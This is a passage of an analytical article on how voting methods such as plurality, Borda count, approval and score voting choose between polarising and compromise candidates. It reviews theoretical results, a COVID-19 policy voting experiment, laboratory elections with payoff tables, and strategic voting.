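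Putting more weight on second places therefore never helps a polarising candidate against one who isn't. A polarising candidate may still win, though, and the added weight can replace one polarising winner with another, as happens above when λ rises from 0 to 0.25. In the earlier example with groups of 48, 32 and 20 percent, C, the only candidate who isn't polarising, wins only if λ is above 0.8. Nobody ranks C first, and a fifth of the voters rank C last.

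Taken alone, the theorem supports anti-plurality, but Barbaro does not recommend the rule. According to the 2024 version, the public probably would not accept a rule that prevents voters from showing whom they favour.

### Voters with opposite rankings

In the 42-40-18 example, we can pair 40 of the voters who rank A, C, B with the 40 who hold the opposite ranking, B, C, A. In a head-to-head comparison, each pair's votes cancel out. Under a scoring rule, each pair gives 1 point to A, 1 to B and 2λ to C. The three candidates therefore tie under the Borda count, but C gets nothing under plurality and twice as many points as A or B under anti-plurality. Without these pairs, two voters who rank A, C, B and 18 who rank C, B, A remain. C clearly wins among those 20, so the methods disagree only because they treat the other 80 differently.

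Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, proves that in every three-candidate election, pairs of voters with opposite rankings cause all the differences between scoring rules but have no effect on head-to-head majorities or the Borda ranking. A polarised electorate has many such pairs, so the result depends heavily on the choice of scoring rule.

Even in a small group, three methods can choose three different winners. In Saari (2008), *Mathematics and Voting*, 11 members of a university department choose a new chair. Three rank the candidates A > B > C, two rank them A > C > B, two B > C > A and four C > B > A. A wins under plurality, B wins if everyone votes for two candidates, and C wins under the Borda count. Saari built the example by starting with one voter who ranks the candidates C > B > A and adding five pairs of voters with opposite rankings. The Borda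 count and the head-to-head majorities still produce the first voter's ranking.

Saari argues that ballots with opposite rankings should cancel out, and considers this a strong reason to prefer the Borda count. But this is a judgement about fairness, and someone looking for a compromise might disagree. If two voters have opposite views of A and B and both rank C in the middle, that person might think their ballots should count in C's favour.

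Scoring rules can also disagree when voters are not polarised. Saari reports a calculation with Tataru for close three-candidate elections in which voters are, on average, spread evenly over the six possible rankings. In 69 percent of these elections, changing λ alters the collective ranking, though not always the winner.

Gehrlein and Lepelley studied how well different rules reproduce the ranking given by head-to-head majorities. They assumed that every possible division of voters among the rankings was equally likely, then varied measures such as k and r. The Borda count performed fairly steadily throughout and beat plurality and anti-plurality on every measure, especially those for middle places, including r. Plurality's chance of electing the Condorcet loser can exceed 15 percent when many voters rank each candidate first. In *The Condorcet Efficiency of Voting Rules with Mutually Coherent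 Voter Preferences*, Gehrlein, Lepelley and Smaoui (2011) studied how often five rules elect the Condorcet winner and again favoured the Borda count, as a compromise.

### When the Borda count overrides a majority

The Borda count sometimes defeats a polarising candidate who is the first choice of most voters. Suppose 42 percent of voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 13 percent rank them A, C, B and 45 percent rank them B, C, A, as in profile 2. A is the first choice of 55 percent and is therefore the Condorcet winner. But with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, B wins the Borda count with 132 points per 100 voters, against 110 for A and 58 for C.

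This resembles the two-option example, which had the same 55 to 45 split. Of A's 55 voters, 42 put A one place above B, while all 45 of B's voters put B two places above A. The Borda count treats the preference of each of those 45 voters as twice as strong as that of each of the 42.

The 45 voters' preference for B over A may not really be twice as strong, because they might like C only slightly more than A. If C withdrew, A would win the Borda count by 55 to 45, even though the voters' opinions of A and B hadn't changed. The result between A and B therefore depends on whether the last-placed candidate runs. We can't determine from the model whether a voting method should ever pass over a majority's first choice.

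It is also debatable whether B should count as the less divisive candidate. Only 13 percent rank B last here, but that share grows with the number of moderates. Barbaro acknowledges that B could reasonably count as polarising too as the moderates approach a third of the electorate. By that point, A wins under all three methods.

### Why approval voting has no fixed effect

Approval voting has no fixed λ. It gives the same result as plurality if each voter approves of one candidate, and the same result as anti-plurality if each voter approves of two. In the 42-40-18 example, A wins with 42 percent approval in the first case, and C wins with 100 percent in the second.

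When voters have different cut-offs for approval, approval voting can help a polarising candidate more than plurality does. Barbaro describes how this can happen in profile 1. Suppose 44 percent rank A, B, C and approve only of A, 38 percent rank B, C, A and approve only of B, and 18 percent rank B, A, C and approve of B and A. A wins with 62 percent approval to B's 56, yet 56 percent rank B first, nobody ranks B last, and B would win under every scoring rule. A wins because the moderate 18 percent also approve of A, even though they prefer B.

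Disapprovals would prevent it here, because if the same voters used CAV and also disapproved of their last choice, B would win with a net score of 56 to A's 24. In general, if everyone approves of their first choice, stays neutral on their second and disapproves of their third, the marks of +1, 0 and −1 are equally spaced, like Borda points. CAV then elects the Borda winner, and both of Barbaro's theorems apply to it. But if everyone approves of their first choice and stays neutral on the rest, CAV gives the same result as plurality.

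These examples show what can happen, but approval voting may still do better than plurality on average. Gehrlein, Lepelley and Moyouwou (2016), in *A note on Approval Voting and electing the Condorcet loser*, calculated that approval voting is much less likely than plurality to elect the Condorcet loser in large three-candidate elections. Barbaro also concedes that three candidates are too few to show the effect of approval voting properly.

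### More candidates and less tidy voters

Barbaro says that the main results also hold with more than three candidates, and that having three favours a polarising candidate most. The model leaves out strategic voting and assumes that everyone in a group ranks the candidates the same way, whereas rankings within real groups vary.

*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. It places 5,000 voters on a map with an economic axis and a social axis, each running from 0 to 1. In the polarised scenario, 55 percent of the voters cluster around a point on the right and 45 percent around a point on the left. Two of the five candidates are on each side, and one is in the gap between the clusters. Voters prefer closer candidates and vote sincerely. Mukherjee measures how far each result is from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to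 all voters, which lies in the gap.

Plurality, a two-round runoff and instant-runoff voting all elect the larger cluster's candidate, who is 0.2321 from the median. The closest winner under any standard system is only 0.0278 from the median, so it must be the centrist. Runoffs fail because they eliminate the centrist early, as in the 42-40-18 example, where C goes out first and B then beats A by 58 to 42.

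Approval voting also fails to elect the centrist, but this again depends on the cut-off. Each simulated voter approves of every candidate within a fixed multiple of the distance to their favourite. If the multiple were two, for example, a voter 0.05 from their favourite would approve only of candidates within 0.1. The larger cluster's candidate stands at its centre, so many of its voters are very close to their favourite and would approve of few others, if any. With a more generous cut-off, the centrist might have won.

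In the scenario with a single cluster of voters, the Borda count, score voting and a Condorcet method all produced the same outcome. This fits the two-option example, in which the methods agreed once the minority's opposition became mild. However, distance from the median measures only how central a winner is, so treating it as a measure of success assumes that the most central candidate should win.

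Barbaro and Mukherjee both assume that voters rank every candidate. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* examines how much such assumptions matter, using data from a large survey of American voters. An earlier model, which assumed complete rankings and full knowledge of where the candidates stood, had found that Condorcet methods elect much more moderate winners than instant-runoff voting does. When the paper allowed for incomplete ballots and other realistic behaviour, the difference largely disappeared.

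Incomplete ballots can also undo the Borda count's advantage. In the 42-40-18 example, C wins under the MBC if everyone ranks all three candidates. If A's supporters and despisers rank only their favourites while the moderates still rank everyone, B gets 76 points per 100 voters, A gets 60 and C gets 54. C, the consensus candidate, falls from first place to last even though no voter's opinion has changed.

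## What happened when the same people voted on COVID-19 policy by all four methods?

The examples so far work out all four ballots from one fixed set of opinions. Real voters fill in each ballot separately, and their answers may not be consistent. In July 2021, Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues asked 120 people to vote on the same questions by plurality, CAV, score voting and the MBC. They report in *How voting rules impact legitimacy* (2024) that only one of the four questions about COVID-19 had the same winner under every method.

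The participants were 25 years old on average and came from 22 countries. They took part online in three sessions, received a fixed 15 Swiss francs, and voted on their phones with an app called VoteLab. In *VoteLab*, Kunz, Banaie and colleagues (2023) describe the app as an open-source tool for setting up voting experiments without writing code. It offers seven voting methods and records how long people take to vote and whether they change their choices.

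The researchers mainly wanted to know which methods people regard as legitimate. The study's registry entry, *How Voting Rules Impact Legitimacy* (2021), gives the original title as "The Impact of Consensus-Orientation on Legitimacy Ratings". They chose the number of participants to get stable legitimacy ratings, not to measure how often the methods agree.

### What people voted on

Participants first voted on colours. They had to imagine that everyone in the experiment was jointly choosing a colour that they would see every day. The options were yellow, black, green, blue and red. They then voted on four questions about COVID-19, with five options each. *Preferential voting prevails as most legitimate in polarized decision-making contexts* (Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the article, reproduces the questionnaire that introduced these questions. The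 table paraphrases the questions and numbers the options in the questionnaire's order.

| Question | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vaccine:** how should the government regulate vaccines? | Make vaccination mandatory | Make access to facilities and services depend on it | Promote and fund alternatives | Study effectiveness and long-term effects first | Let people choose their vaccine |
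| **Intensive care:** what should give a COVID-19 patient access? | Not having refused vaccination | Not having broken lockdown rules | Not having damaged their own health, e.g. by smoking | Being the oldest | Being the youngest |
| **Protection:** which measure is the most effective one to promote? | Hand washing | Masks | A healthy lifestyle | Vaccination | Distancing |
| **Lockdown:** what else should the government's strategy mitigate? | Mental distress | Government control and loss of freedom | Segregation and inequality | Recession and unemployment | Worse physical health |

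Kunz and colleagues number the options differently. In their list for the protection question, o4 is hand washing and o3 is vaccination. If that numbering were right, 63 percent of participants would have considered hand washing the most effective measure and only 4 percent would have chosen vaccination. That is hard to believe for the summer of 2021, so the table's order is probably right for that question.

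The vaccine question is more doubtful. Kunz and colleagues say it asked what worries people most about the vaccines, with options such as long-term side effects and misuse by governments. The 2023 version of the article contains both wordings, so we can't be sure what the winning options were.

Each participant answered every COVID-19 question on a new ballot for each method, casting 16 votes in total. The methods always came in the same order: plurality, CAV, score voting, MBC. Hausladen and colleagues reasoned that early votes influence later ones because people like to be consistent, so they started with the easiest ballot and made the task gradually harder.

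Only the ballot format varied, and the option with the highest total always won. The 2024 article gives the score voting scale as 0 to 4, but the practice round used 0 to 5, and Kunz and colleagues also describe six levels.

### The winners

Hausladen and colleagues report these winners:

| Question | Plurality | CAV | Score voting | MBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | o2 | o4 | o4 | o4 |
| Intensive care | o5 | o2 | o1 | o1 |
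| Protection | o4 | o4 | o4 | o4 |
| Lockdown | o4 | o4 | o4 | o1 |

Comparing the methods in pairs on each question gives 24 comparisons, and the winners match in 13. If every method had picked one of the five options at random, we would expect about five matches. Score voting agrees with CAV and with the MBC on three questions each, while plurality and the MBC agree only on protection.

Many of these results were very close. Kunz and colleagues list each option's share of the votes or points, from which we can calculate how far the winner was ahead of the runner-up, in percentage points:

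| Question | Plurality | CAV | Score voting | MBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | o2 by 8.5 | o4 by 0.1 | o4 by 2.2 | o5 by 0.3 |
| Intensive care | o5 by 0.1 | o2 by 0.5 | o1 by 1.3 | o1 by 0.7 |
| Protection | o4 by 47.1 | o4 by 0.7 | o4 by 3.7 | o4 by 5.0 |
| Lockdown | o4 by 5.5 | o4 by 0.9 | o4 by 0.6 | o1 by 0.7 |

The two publications disagree about which option won the vaccine question under the modified Borda count (MBC). Kunz and colleagues report o5 ahead of o4 by 22.5 percent to 22.2 percent, whereas the article names o4 as the winner. If o5 won, only 11 of the 24 comparisons match.

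On intensive care, o5 led o1 by 0.1 percentage points under plurality. One vote out of 120 is worth 0.8 points, so these two leading options probably tied. If o1 had won the tie, plurality would have agreed with score voting and the MBC, and the number of matches in the article would have been 15 instead of 13.

The clearest disagreement is over o2 on the vaccine question. It won under plurality by a comfortable margin but came third under score voting and the MBC and fourth under CAV. Many people liked it best, but it had little support from everyone else.

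The methods agreed much more about which option should come last than about which should win, so comparing only the winners understates their agreement. According to the shares, the last-placed option matches in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and all three mismatches involve plurality on the vaccine question. On protection, all four methods produced the same complete ranking. On lockdown, plurality, CAV and score voting produced identical rankings, and the MBC only swapped the top two options.

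### Did the voters change their answers?

Some of the differences between the winners may come from people answering differently when they saw a question again, rather than from the methods themselves.

To check for this, Hausladen and colleagues gave each option a four-digit code for each voter, with one digit per method in the order people used them. A digit is 1 if the option got or shared the voter's highest mark under that method, and 0 otherwise. An option coded 1111 came top on all four ballots. The code 0110 can also belong to a consistent voter, because CAV and score voting allow ties for first place. But the researchers counted a voter as inconsistent if an option was their first choice under plurality but not under the MBC, or the other way round.

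With 120 people and four questions, there could be at most 480 codes of 1111. There were far fewer, and Hausladen and colleagues conclude that 32.8 percent of voters did not vote consistently. This figure seems to be a share of answers rather than voters, because each person could contribute up to four codes. The only inconsistent code among the five most common was 1110, which means that the person's favourite lost first place on the last ballot, the MBC. These people may have changed their minds, become tired or misunderstood the ranking screen. Because the MBC always came last, we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of its position.

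The figure could overstate how often people changed their opinions. Someone who likes two options equally has to break the tie under plurality and again under the MBC, and counts as inconsistent if they break it differently. But the codes record only first places, so someone could completely reorder their other four options without affecting the figure, even though this could change the winner under CAV, score voting or the MBC.

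An inconsistency rate of 32.8 percent amounts to about 39 of the 120 people per question, which could easily have decided some of the results. On lockdown, only the MBC elected o1. If all 120 people ranked all five options, they gave out 1,800 points in total, so o1's lead of 0.7 percent was about 13 points. If seven people who ranked o1 just above o4 had swapped them, o4 would have won under all four methods.

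A better way to compare the counting alone would be to derive each person's plurality, CAV and MBC ballots from their score ballot, as in the 100-voter example. This would require some assumptions about ties and cut-offs, but no one's opinion could change between methods. Hausladen and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could do this.

Tactical voting probably explains little. The votes had no effect on policy. When the researchers asked people whether they had adjusted their votes to influence the outcome, they found only one case among 62 written replies.

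Hausladen and colleagues also found no significant difference between the questions in the number of 1111 codes, and inferred that consistency is a personal trait. That doesn't follow, because equal numbers could come from the same people being inconsistent on every question or from different people on each one.

### Measuring how polarised the questions were

Hausladen and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters more when preferences are more polarised. They base this on two measures, the standard deviation and divisiveness.

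The standard deviation describes how widely one voter's ratings of the five options are spread. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the usual formula is

σ = √( [(s₁ − s̄)² + … + (s₅ − s̄)²] / 4 )

where s₁ to s₅ are the voter's ratings and s̄ is their average. The researchers calculated this for each person's ballots and took the median for each question, leaving out plurality. The medians were 0.447 for intensive care, 0.435 for vaccine, 0.415 for lockdown and 0.395 for protection.

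The standard deviation measures how much each voter's own scores vary. If everyone gives one option a 1 and the other four a 0, it is 0.447 for every voter, whether they all choose the same option or split evenly between two. Hausladen and colleagues argue that high standard deviations indicate polarisation when people's rankings also conflict, but the standard deviations can't show whether the rankings conflict.

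It also depends heavily on how people fill in their ballots. If a voter spaces the five options evenly, at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.395. Picking out one option instead of spacing all five evenly therefore changes the standard deviation by as much as the difference between the highest and lowest medians.

Divisiveness is designed to measure disagreement between voters. Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, introduced it to find out which policy proposals split the users of an online platform. To calculate it for an option x, we compare x with another option y and divide the voters into those who prefer x and those who prefer y. We then take the difference between x's average score in each group, and repeat this for every other option:

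D(x) = the average, over all other options y, of | S(x among voters who prefer x to y) − S(x among voters who prefer y to x) |

In the 42-40-18 example, with 1, ½ and 0 points for first, second and third place, A's divisiveness is 1 because everyone ranks A either first or last. B's divisiveness is 0.85, and C, the consensus candidate, has a divisiveness of 0.15.

An option's divisiveness may have little to do with its popularity. Navarrete and colleagues asked volunteers to choose among 120 proposals from the candidates in the 2022 French presidential election. The two most divisive were a constituent assembly to create a Sixth Republic, which ranked 11th in popularity, and a promise not to send French soldiers to Ukraine, which ranked 89th.

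A weakness of this definition is that it ignores group size. In *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023) give an example with ten voters, in which nine rank an option first and one ranks it last. That single dissenter gives the option a divisiveness of 1, the highest possible value. They propose a version that multiplies each difference by 4 × (share who prefer x) × (share who prefer y). This weight is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for nine against one, so the option's divisiveness falls to 0.36.

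Hausladen and colleagues use a version without these weights and average it over the options to get a figure for each question and method. Under plurality this figure is always 1, whether the voters split 60 to 60 or 119 to 1, because everyone who prefers x to y has voted for x and nobody who prefers y has.

Hausladen and colleagues' interpretation of divisiveness suggests that it may not capture disagreement between voters under the other methods either. In the 2023 version, they explain low divisiveness as a sign that people gave the options similar scores and found them hard to rank. That describes how clearly each person distinguishes between the options, much as the standard deviation does.

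### Did the more polarised questions depend more on the method?

The standard deviation results fit the researchers' conclusion. The intensive care question has the highest median, and one of the six pairs of methods matches. The vaccine and lockdown questions are in the middle, with three matching pairs each. The protection question has the lowest median, and all six pairs match. But with only four questions, a random order would fit the conclusion this well one time in twelve.

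Divisiveness fits the results less well. The 2023 version gives medians of 0.613, 0.579, 0.452 and 0.45, with the two higher values for intensive care and vaccine. The article describes protection as only the second lowest, just above lockdown, and the difference between those two is not statistically significant. Yet the methods all agree on protection but produce two different winners for lockdown.

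A simpler explanation for the agreement on protection is that the question had a clear favourite. Under plurality, o4 got 62.9 percent of the vote, while no option on the other questions got more than 37 percent. An option that most people like best has a large advantage under all four methods. One could call a question with such an option less polarised, but neither measure is designed to detect a clear favourite.

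The colour vote also counts against the conclusion. Blue won under plurality and score voting, yellow under CAV and red under the MBC, so only one of the six pairs of methods agreed. Agreement was no higher than on intensive care, although the researchers included colours as a neutral topic. People probably had weak preferences among several colours they liked, which could produce close results and different winners without any polarisation.

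The experiment is therefore compatible with the theory that polarisation makes voting methods disagree, but tests it only weakly. The researchers also asked participants how polarised society was on each COVID-19 statement, and these answers might have measured polarisation more directly than the spread of participants' ratings.

### The comparison with a Condorcet count

To check whether the results depended on adding up points, the researchers also looked for the Condorcet winner on each set of ballots. They say that this gives similar results. The 2023 version lists the winners:

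| Ballots | Vaccine | Intensive care | Protection | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | o1 | o3 | o3 | o2 |
| CAV | o2 | o5 | o4 | o4 |
| Score voting | o4 | o3 | o3 | o5 |
| MBC | o2 | o1 | o3 | o2 |

As before, the winner changes with the ballot, and protection varies least. But only four of the 16 winners match the winners by total points, and no question has the same winner on all four ballots.

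The plurality row can't be right if the options have the same numbers as before. On a plurality ballot, a voter shows a preference only for the option they name, so one option beats another head to head exactly when more people name it. The Condorcet winner must therefore be the plurality winner, yet the two differ on all four questions. On protection, the table lists o3, which 3.9 percent of people chose, instead of o4, which 62.9 percent chose. Either the options are in a different order here or the calculation contains a mistake, so we can't learn much about the other rows from this check.

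### Which methods people considered legitimate

After voting on colours, and again after voting on COVID-19, participants rated each method from 0 to 4. They had to say how far they agreed that they would comply with the result and accept it as fair, reflecting their own and other people's opinions. The 2023 version gives these averages:

| Method | Colours, mean | Colours, median | COVID-19, mean | COVID-19, median |
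|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2.26 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| CAV | 2.59 | 3 | 2.60 | 3 |
| Score voting | 2.96 | 3 | 3.21 | 4 |
| MBC | 2.84 | 3 | 2.74 | 3 |

Plurality was rated lowest on both topics and was the only method whose rating was substantially lower on COVID-19 than on colours. Its median dropped from 3 to 1, but its mean fell by only about half a point, so the medians make the change look larger than it was. Score voting was rated slightly higher on COVID-19 than on colours, and the other two methods' ratings hardly changed. The 2024 article gives score voting's COVID-19 median as 3 instead of 4.

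The article also seems to have swapped some of its statistical comparisons. It says that people rated score voting and the MBC as equally legitimate on COVID-19, and suggests this is because the MBC lets them leave out policies they strongly dislike. But in the test results in the 2023 version, score voting was rated significantly more legitimate than the MBC on COVID-19, and the two did not differ significantly on colours. The averages in the table fit these results better.

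Hausladen and colleagues then compared people who voted consistently with those who did not:

| Method | Consistent, mean | Inconsistent, mean | Consistent, median | Inconsistent, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1 | 2 |
| CAV | 2.62 | 2.56 | 3 | 3 |
| Score voting | 3.36 | 2.93 | 4 | 3 |
| MBC | 2.91 | 2.44 | 3 | 3 |

Consistent voters rated score voting and the MBC significantly higher than inconsistent voters did. The researchers suggest that a detailed ballot suits people with clear preferences and is a burden for everyone else. Inconsistent voters still rated CAV and score voting significantly higher than plurality, though the MBC's advantage over plurality was not significant in that group. The claim in the article's summary that the more detailed methods seem more legitimate than plurality only to people with well-defined preferences therefore goes too far.

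A single rating also doesn't show why someone gave it. A person might give plurality a 1 because they consider it unfair, because it didn't let them express their opinion, or because they wouldn't comply with the result. Hausladen and colleagues justify combining these reasons in one rating by citing earlier research in which acceptance, fairness, trust and representation were closely related. They also found that people with different views on COVID-19 gave similar ratings, which suggests that the ratings were not just a reaction to the policies.

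But the researchers did not examine how winning or losing affects the ratings, and they leave that to future work. People who say they would comply with a result may feel differently after losing, so the ratings are better evidence of which ballots people like using than of which outcomes they would accept.

The order of the tasks could also have affected the ratings. Everyone rated the methods on COVID-19 after rating them on colours, when they had already used each one several times. Choosing a single option may also seem cruder to someone who has just rated and ranked all five. Hausladen and colleagues recommend that policymakers copy this order, moving voters from a simple ballot to more detailed ones over several rounds, which might help undecided people form an opinion. Since every participant used the methods in the same order, the experiment can't show whether that would help.

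## Which methods choose compromises when voters' interests conflict?

In laboratory elections between groups with conflicting interests, approval voting and the Borda count usually elect a compromise more often than plurality does, but they don't always elect the same one. In *Voting for Compromises*, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022) compared the three methods in experiments with 5,820 people. They paid participants according to which option won, so everyone had a known financial reason to prefer some options to others. In the COVID-19 experiment, by contrast, people's opinions could change between ballots.

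### Four artificial societies

Each electorate had three groups of voters, equal in size in most of the experiments. The table shows how many points a voter in each group earned, depending on which option won. In the laboratory, 100 points were worth €20.

| Winning option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest 1 | 95 | 55 | 45 | 195 |
| Self-interest 2 | 45 | 95 | 55 | 195 |
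| Self-interest 3 | 55 | 45 | 95 | 195 |
| Equity | 65 | 65 | 65 | 195 |
| Efficiency (Societies 2 and 3) | 90 | 80 | 40 | 210 |
| Efficiency (Society 4) | 62 | 58 | 90 | 210 |

All four societies have the three self-interest options, each of which is one group's favourite. Society 1 adds equity, which pays everyone the same and is everyone's second choice. Society 2 instead adds efficiency, which has the highest total payoff. Societies 3 and 4 have both. In Society 3, two of the three groups earn more from efficiency than from equity, while in Society 4 only one does.

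Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier call both equity and efficiency compromises. Equity fits the description well because no group ranks it last. Efficiency is a more doubtful compromise in Societies 2 and 3, where it is group 3's worst option. It would also lose a head-to-head vote against self-interest 1, which pays groups 1 and 3 more, and against self-interest 2, which pays groups 2 and 3 more.

In the laboratory experiment, 180 participants formed 30 electorates of six. Each person cast ten ballots under each method. Participants could see the full table of payoffs but learned no results until the end, when one randomly chosen election determined what each electorate earned.

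### What the six-person electorates chose

The table shows the most frequent type of winner, with the three self-interest options added together.

| Society | Plurality | Approval voting | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-interest, 61.1% | Equity, 74.2% | Equity, 96.7% |
| 2 | Self-interest, 66.9% | Efficiency, 55.0% | Self-interest, 61.7% |
| 3 | Self-interest, 54.3% | Efficiency, 58.2% | Equity, 64.8% |
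| 4 | Self-interest, 70.4% | Equity, 57.8% | Equity, 72.8% |

In Society 1, equity won only 38.9 percent of elections under plurality. Its win rate differed much more between the methods than its share of support, which was 28.3 percent of plurality votes and 35.4 percent of Borda points. With six voters, equity averaged 1.7 plurality votes against 1.4 for each self-interest option, so chance often decided the winner. Under the Borda count, equity averaged 12.7 points against 7.8 for each rival.

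The Borda count did not help efficiency in the same way. In Society 2, efficiency won 33.1 percent of elections under plurality and 38.3 percent under the Borda count, not a significant difference. Barbaro found that the Borda count has a theoretical advantage against polarising candidates, but it doesn't favour every alternative to them. If all six voters ranked the options by payoff, self-interest 1 and 2 would get 10 points each and efficiency would get 8, because group 3 would rank efficiency last.

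### Why approval voting and the Borda count choose different compromises

In Society 3, approval voting usually elected efficiency and the Borda count usually elected equity. The table shows what would happen if six voters, two from each group, voted according to their payoffs.

| Option | Everyone approves of two | Everyone approves of three | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
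| Self-interest 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Self-interest 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Equity | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 4 | 12 |

As in the earlier 100-voter example, the result of the approval vote depends on how many options people approve of. Efficiency wins if they approve of two, and equity wins if they approve of three. Participants in the laboratory approved of 2.23 options on average in Society 3, which favours efficiency, but equity might have won if they had approved of slightly more.

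Approval voting and the Borda count most often elected the same option in Societies 1 and 4. In both, equity is the Condorcet winner according to the payoffs, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other option. Societies 2 and 3 have no Condorcet winner. In Society 3, for example, efficiency beats equity, equity beats self-interest 1, and self-interest 1 beats efficiency, each by two groups to one. The two methods agreed when there was a Condorcet winner, but four societies are too few to establish a general rule.

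Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier conclude that approval voting responds more to the majority's interests, because it elected efficiency when two groups gained from it and equity when only one did. Whether that makes it the better method depends on how much weight the losing group deserves. In Society 3, two groups get 25 and 15 more points under efficiency than under equity, while the third gets 25 fewer.

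### Larger and unequal electorates

Another 2,400 people voted online in two electorates of 1,200, one for Society 3 and one for Society 4. In Society 3, a self-interest option won under plurality with less than a quarter of the votes. Efficiency won under approval voting with 692 approvals to equity's 655, and equity won under the Borda count by 2,786 points to 2,592. In Society 4, a self-interest option again won under plurality, and equity won under the other two methods. These results match the laboratory results, though each comes from a single election. The approval vote in Society 3 was fairly close, perhaps because these voters approved of 2.47 options on average.

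The remaining 3,240 participants voted online in electorates of 30. When the groups were equal, the most frequent results were the same as in the laboratory. In Society 3, self-interest options won 66.0 percent of elections under plurality, efficiency won 51.9 percent under approval voting, and equity won 76.9 percent under the Borda count. In Society 4, equity won 87.0 percent under approval voting and 92.6 percent under the Borda count.

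Other electorates were split into groups of 13, 9 and 8 voters. Plurality elected self-interest options in 92.6 percent of these elections in Society 3 and 88.6 percent in Society 4. Under approval voting, the usual winner in Society 3 changed from efficiency to equity, which won 60.2 percent of elections.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier attribute this switch to the smaller benefit from efficiency. With equal groups, efficiency gave the whole electorate 150 points more than equity, but with unequal groups it gave only 10 more. The number of voters who earned more from efficiency than from equity also fell, from 20 to 17. This could be a simpler explanation, because it would reduce approvals of efficiency even if nobody cared about the total. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

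### Strategic voting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

These predictions assume sincere voting, but people may do better by misrepresenting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a method uses voters' rankings to choose a single winner, and at least three options can win, there are situations in which someone gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. The only exception is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. The theorem doesn't establish how common these situations are or how easily voters can recognise them.

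Under the Borda count, one such tactic is "burying", which means ranking a strong rival lower than one's true preference. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, give an example with four voters. One ranks the candidates A > B > C, two rank them B > A > C, and one ranks them C > A > B. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A and B tie with 5 points and C has 2. If the first voter changes their ballot to A > C > B, while still preferring B to C, A wins with 5 points to B's 4.

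Burying is risky if others do it too. Suppose B's two supporters respond by ranking the candidates B, C, A. C then wins with 5 points, against 4 for B and 3 for A, even though three of the four voters like C least. Borda reportedly replied to such criticism that his method was intended only for honest men.

A false ballot can achieve more under other methods than under the Borda count, despite Borda's reputation for being easy to manipulate. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) ask how many extra copies of their honest ballot a voter would need to do as well as with their best false ballot. In the four-voter example, one extra copy is enough, because a second A, B, C ballot would put A ahead of B by 7 points to 6.

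With m options, a Borda voter can need up to m − 2 extra ballots, however large the electorate. Under plurality, the maximum is about half the number of voters. With five options and 1,200 voters, the figures are 3 and 600. The plurality figure is so high because a voter can abandon a hopeless favourite and break a tie between the two leaders, whereas extra votes for the favourite achieve nothing until it catches up. Berker and colleagues also prove that no method that treats voters equally and allows any option to win can guarantee a figure below m − 2 for electorates of every size.

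This measures how much a voter can gain from a false ballot, but gives little indication of how easily they can find one. Dellis and Kröger tested that by showing participants the ballots of three computerised voters before participants cast their own. People found the best ballot more often under the Borda count than under instant-runoff voting, and they improved with experience only under the Borda count.

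Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra (2025) point out in *The framing of elections* that the theorem doesn't apply directly to approval voting, because a ranking doesn't determine which options a voter approves of. Approval voters can still vote tactically by moving their cut-off for approval. Someone who fears that a disliked option will win can approve of a second choice as well as a favourite without misrepresenting their preferences.

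### How sincerely did people vote?

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier found many insincere ballots under plurality and the Borda count, but few under approval voting. This comparison favours approval voting because it gives each voter several sincere ballots. With five options, a voter can approve of their top one, two, three, four or all five, so five of the 31 possible ballots are sincere. Under the Borda count, only one of the 120 possible rankings is sincere, so a voter who swaps two unimportant options counts as insincere.

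Some plurality voters apparently abandoned options they thought could not win. Among voters who gained more from efficiency than equity, support for efficiency under plurality fell from 37.5 percent in Society 3, where they were the majority, to 20.0 percent in Society 4, where they were the minority. Their support for efficiency barely changed under the other two methods.

Compromises often benefited when people didn't vote according to their payoff rankings. If everyone had voted for their most profitable option, equity and efficiency would never have won under plurality. Some people may have genuinely preferred a fairer result to a larger payment. To test this, the researchers asked laboratory participants to rank the options in a separate task. One randomly chosen person's ranking decided the result, so nobody had a reason to misreport their preferences. Between 11 and 13 percent preferred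 equity to their most profitable option at least once.

The researchers used these rankings to estimate that Equity would have won 12 percent of elections in Society 1 under instant-runoff voting, compared with 38.9 percent under plurality. But the plurality figure comes from real votes, many of them strategic, while the instant-runoff estimate assumes that everyone votes sincerely. The comparison therefore doesn't show that instant-runoff voting is worse than plurality at finding compromises.

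Other research also suggests that strategic voting can improve results. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) describes simulations by Lehtinen in which strategic voting made plurality and the Borda count more likely to elect the option with the highest total benefit, but made little difference under approval voting. *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020) describes an experiment by Bassi with students at New York University, which suggested that plurality was harder to manipulate than approval voting and better for the group as a whole.

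### What changes when voters learn from past elections?

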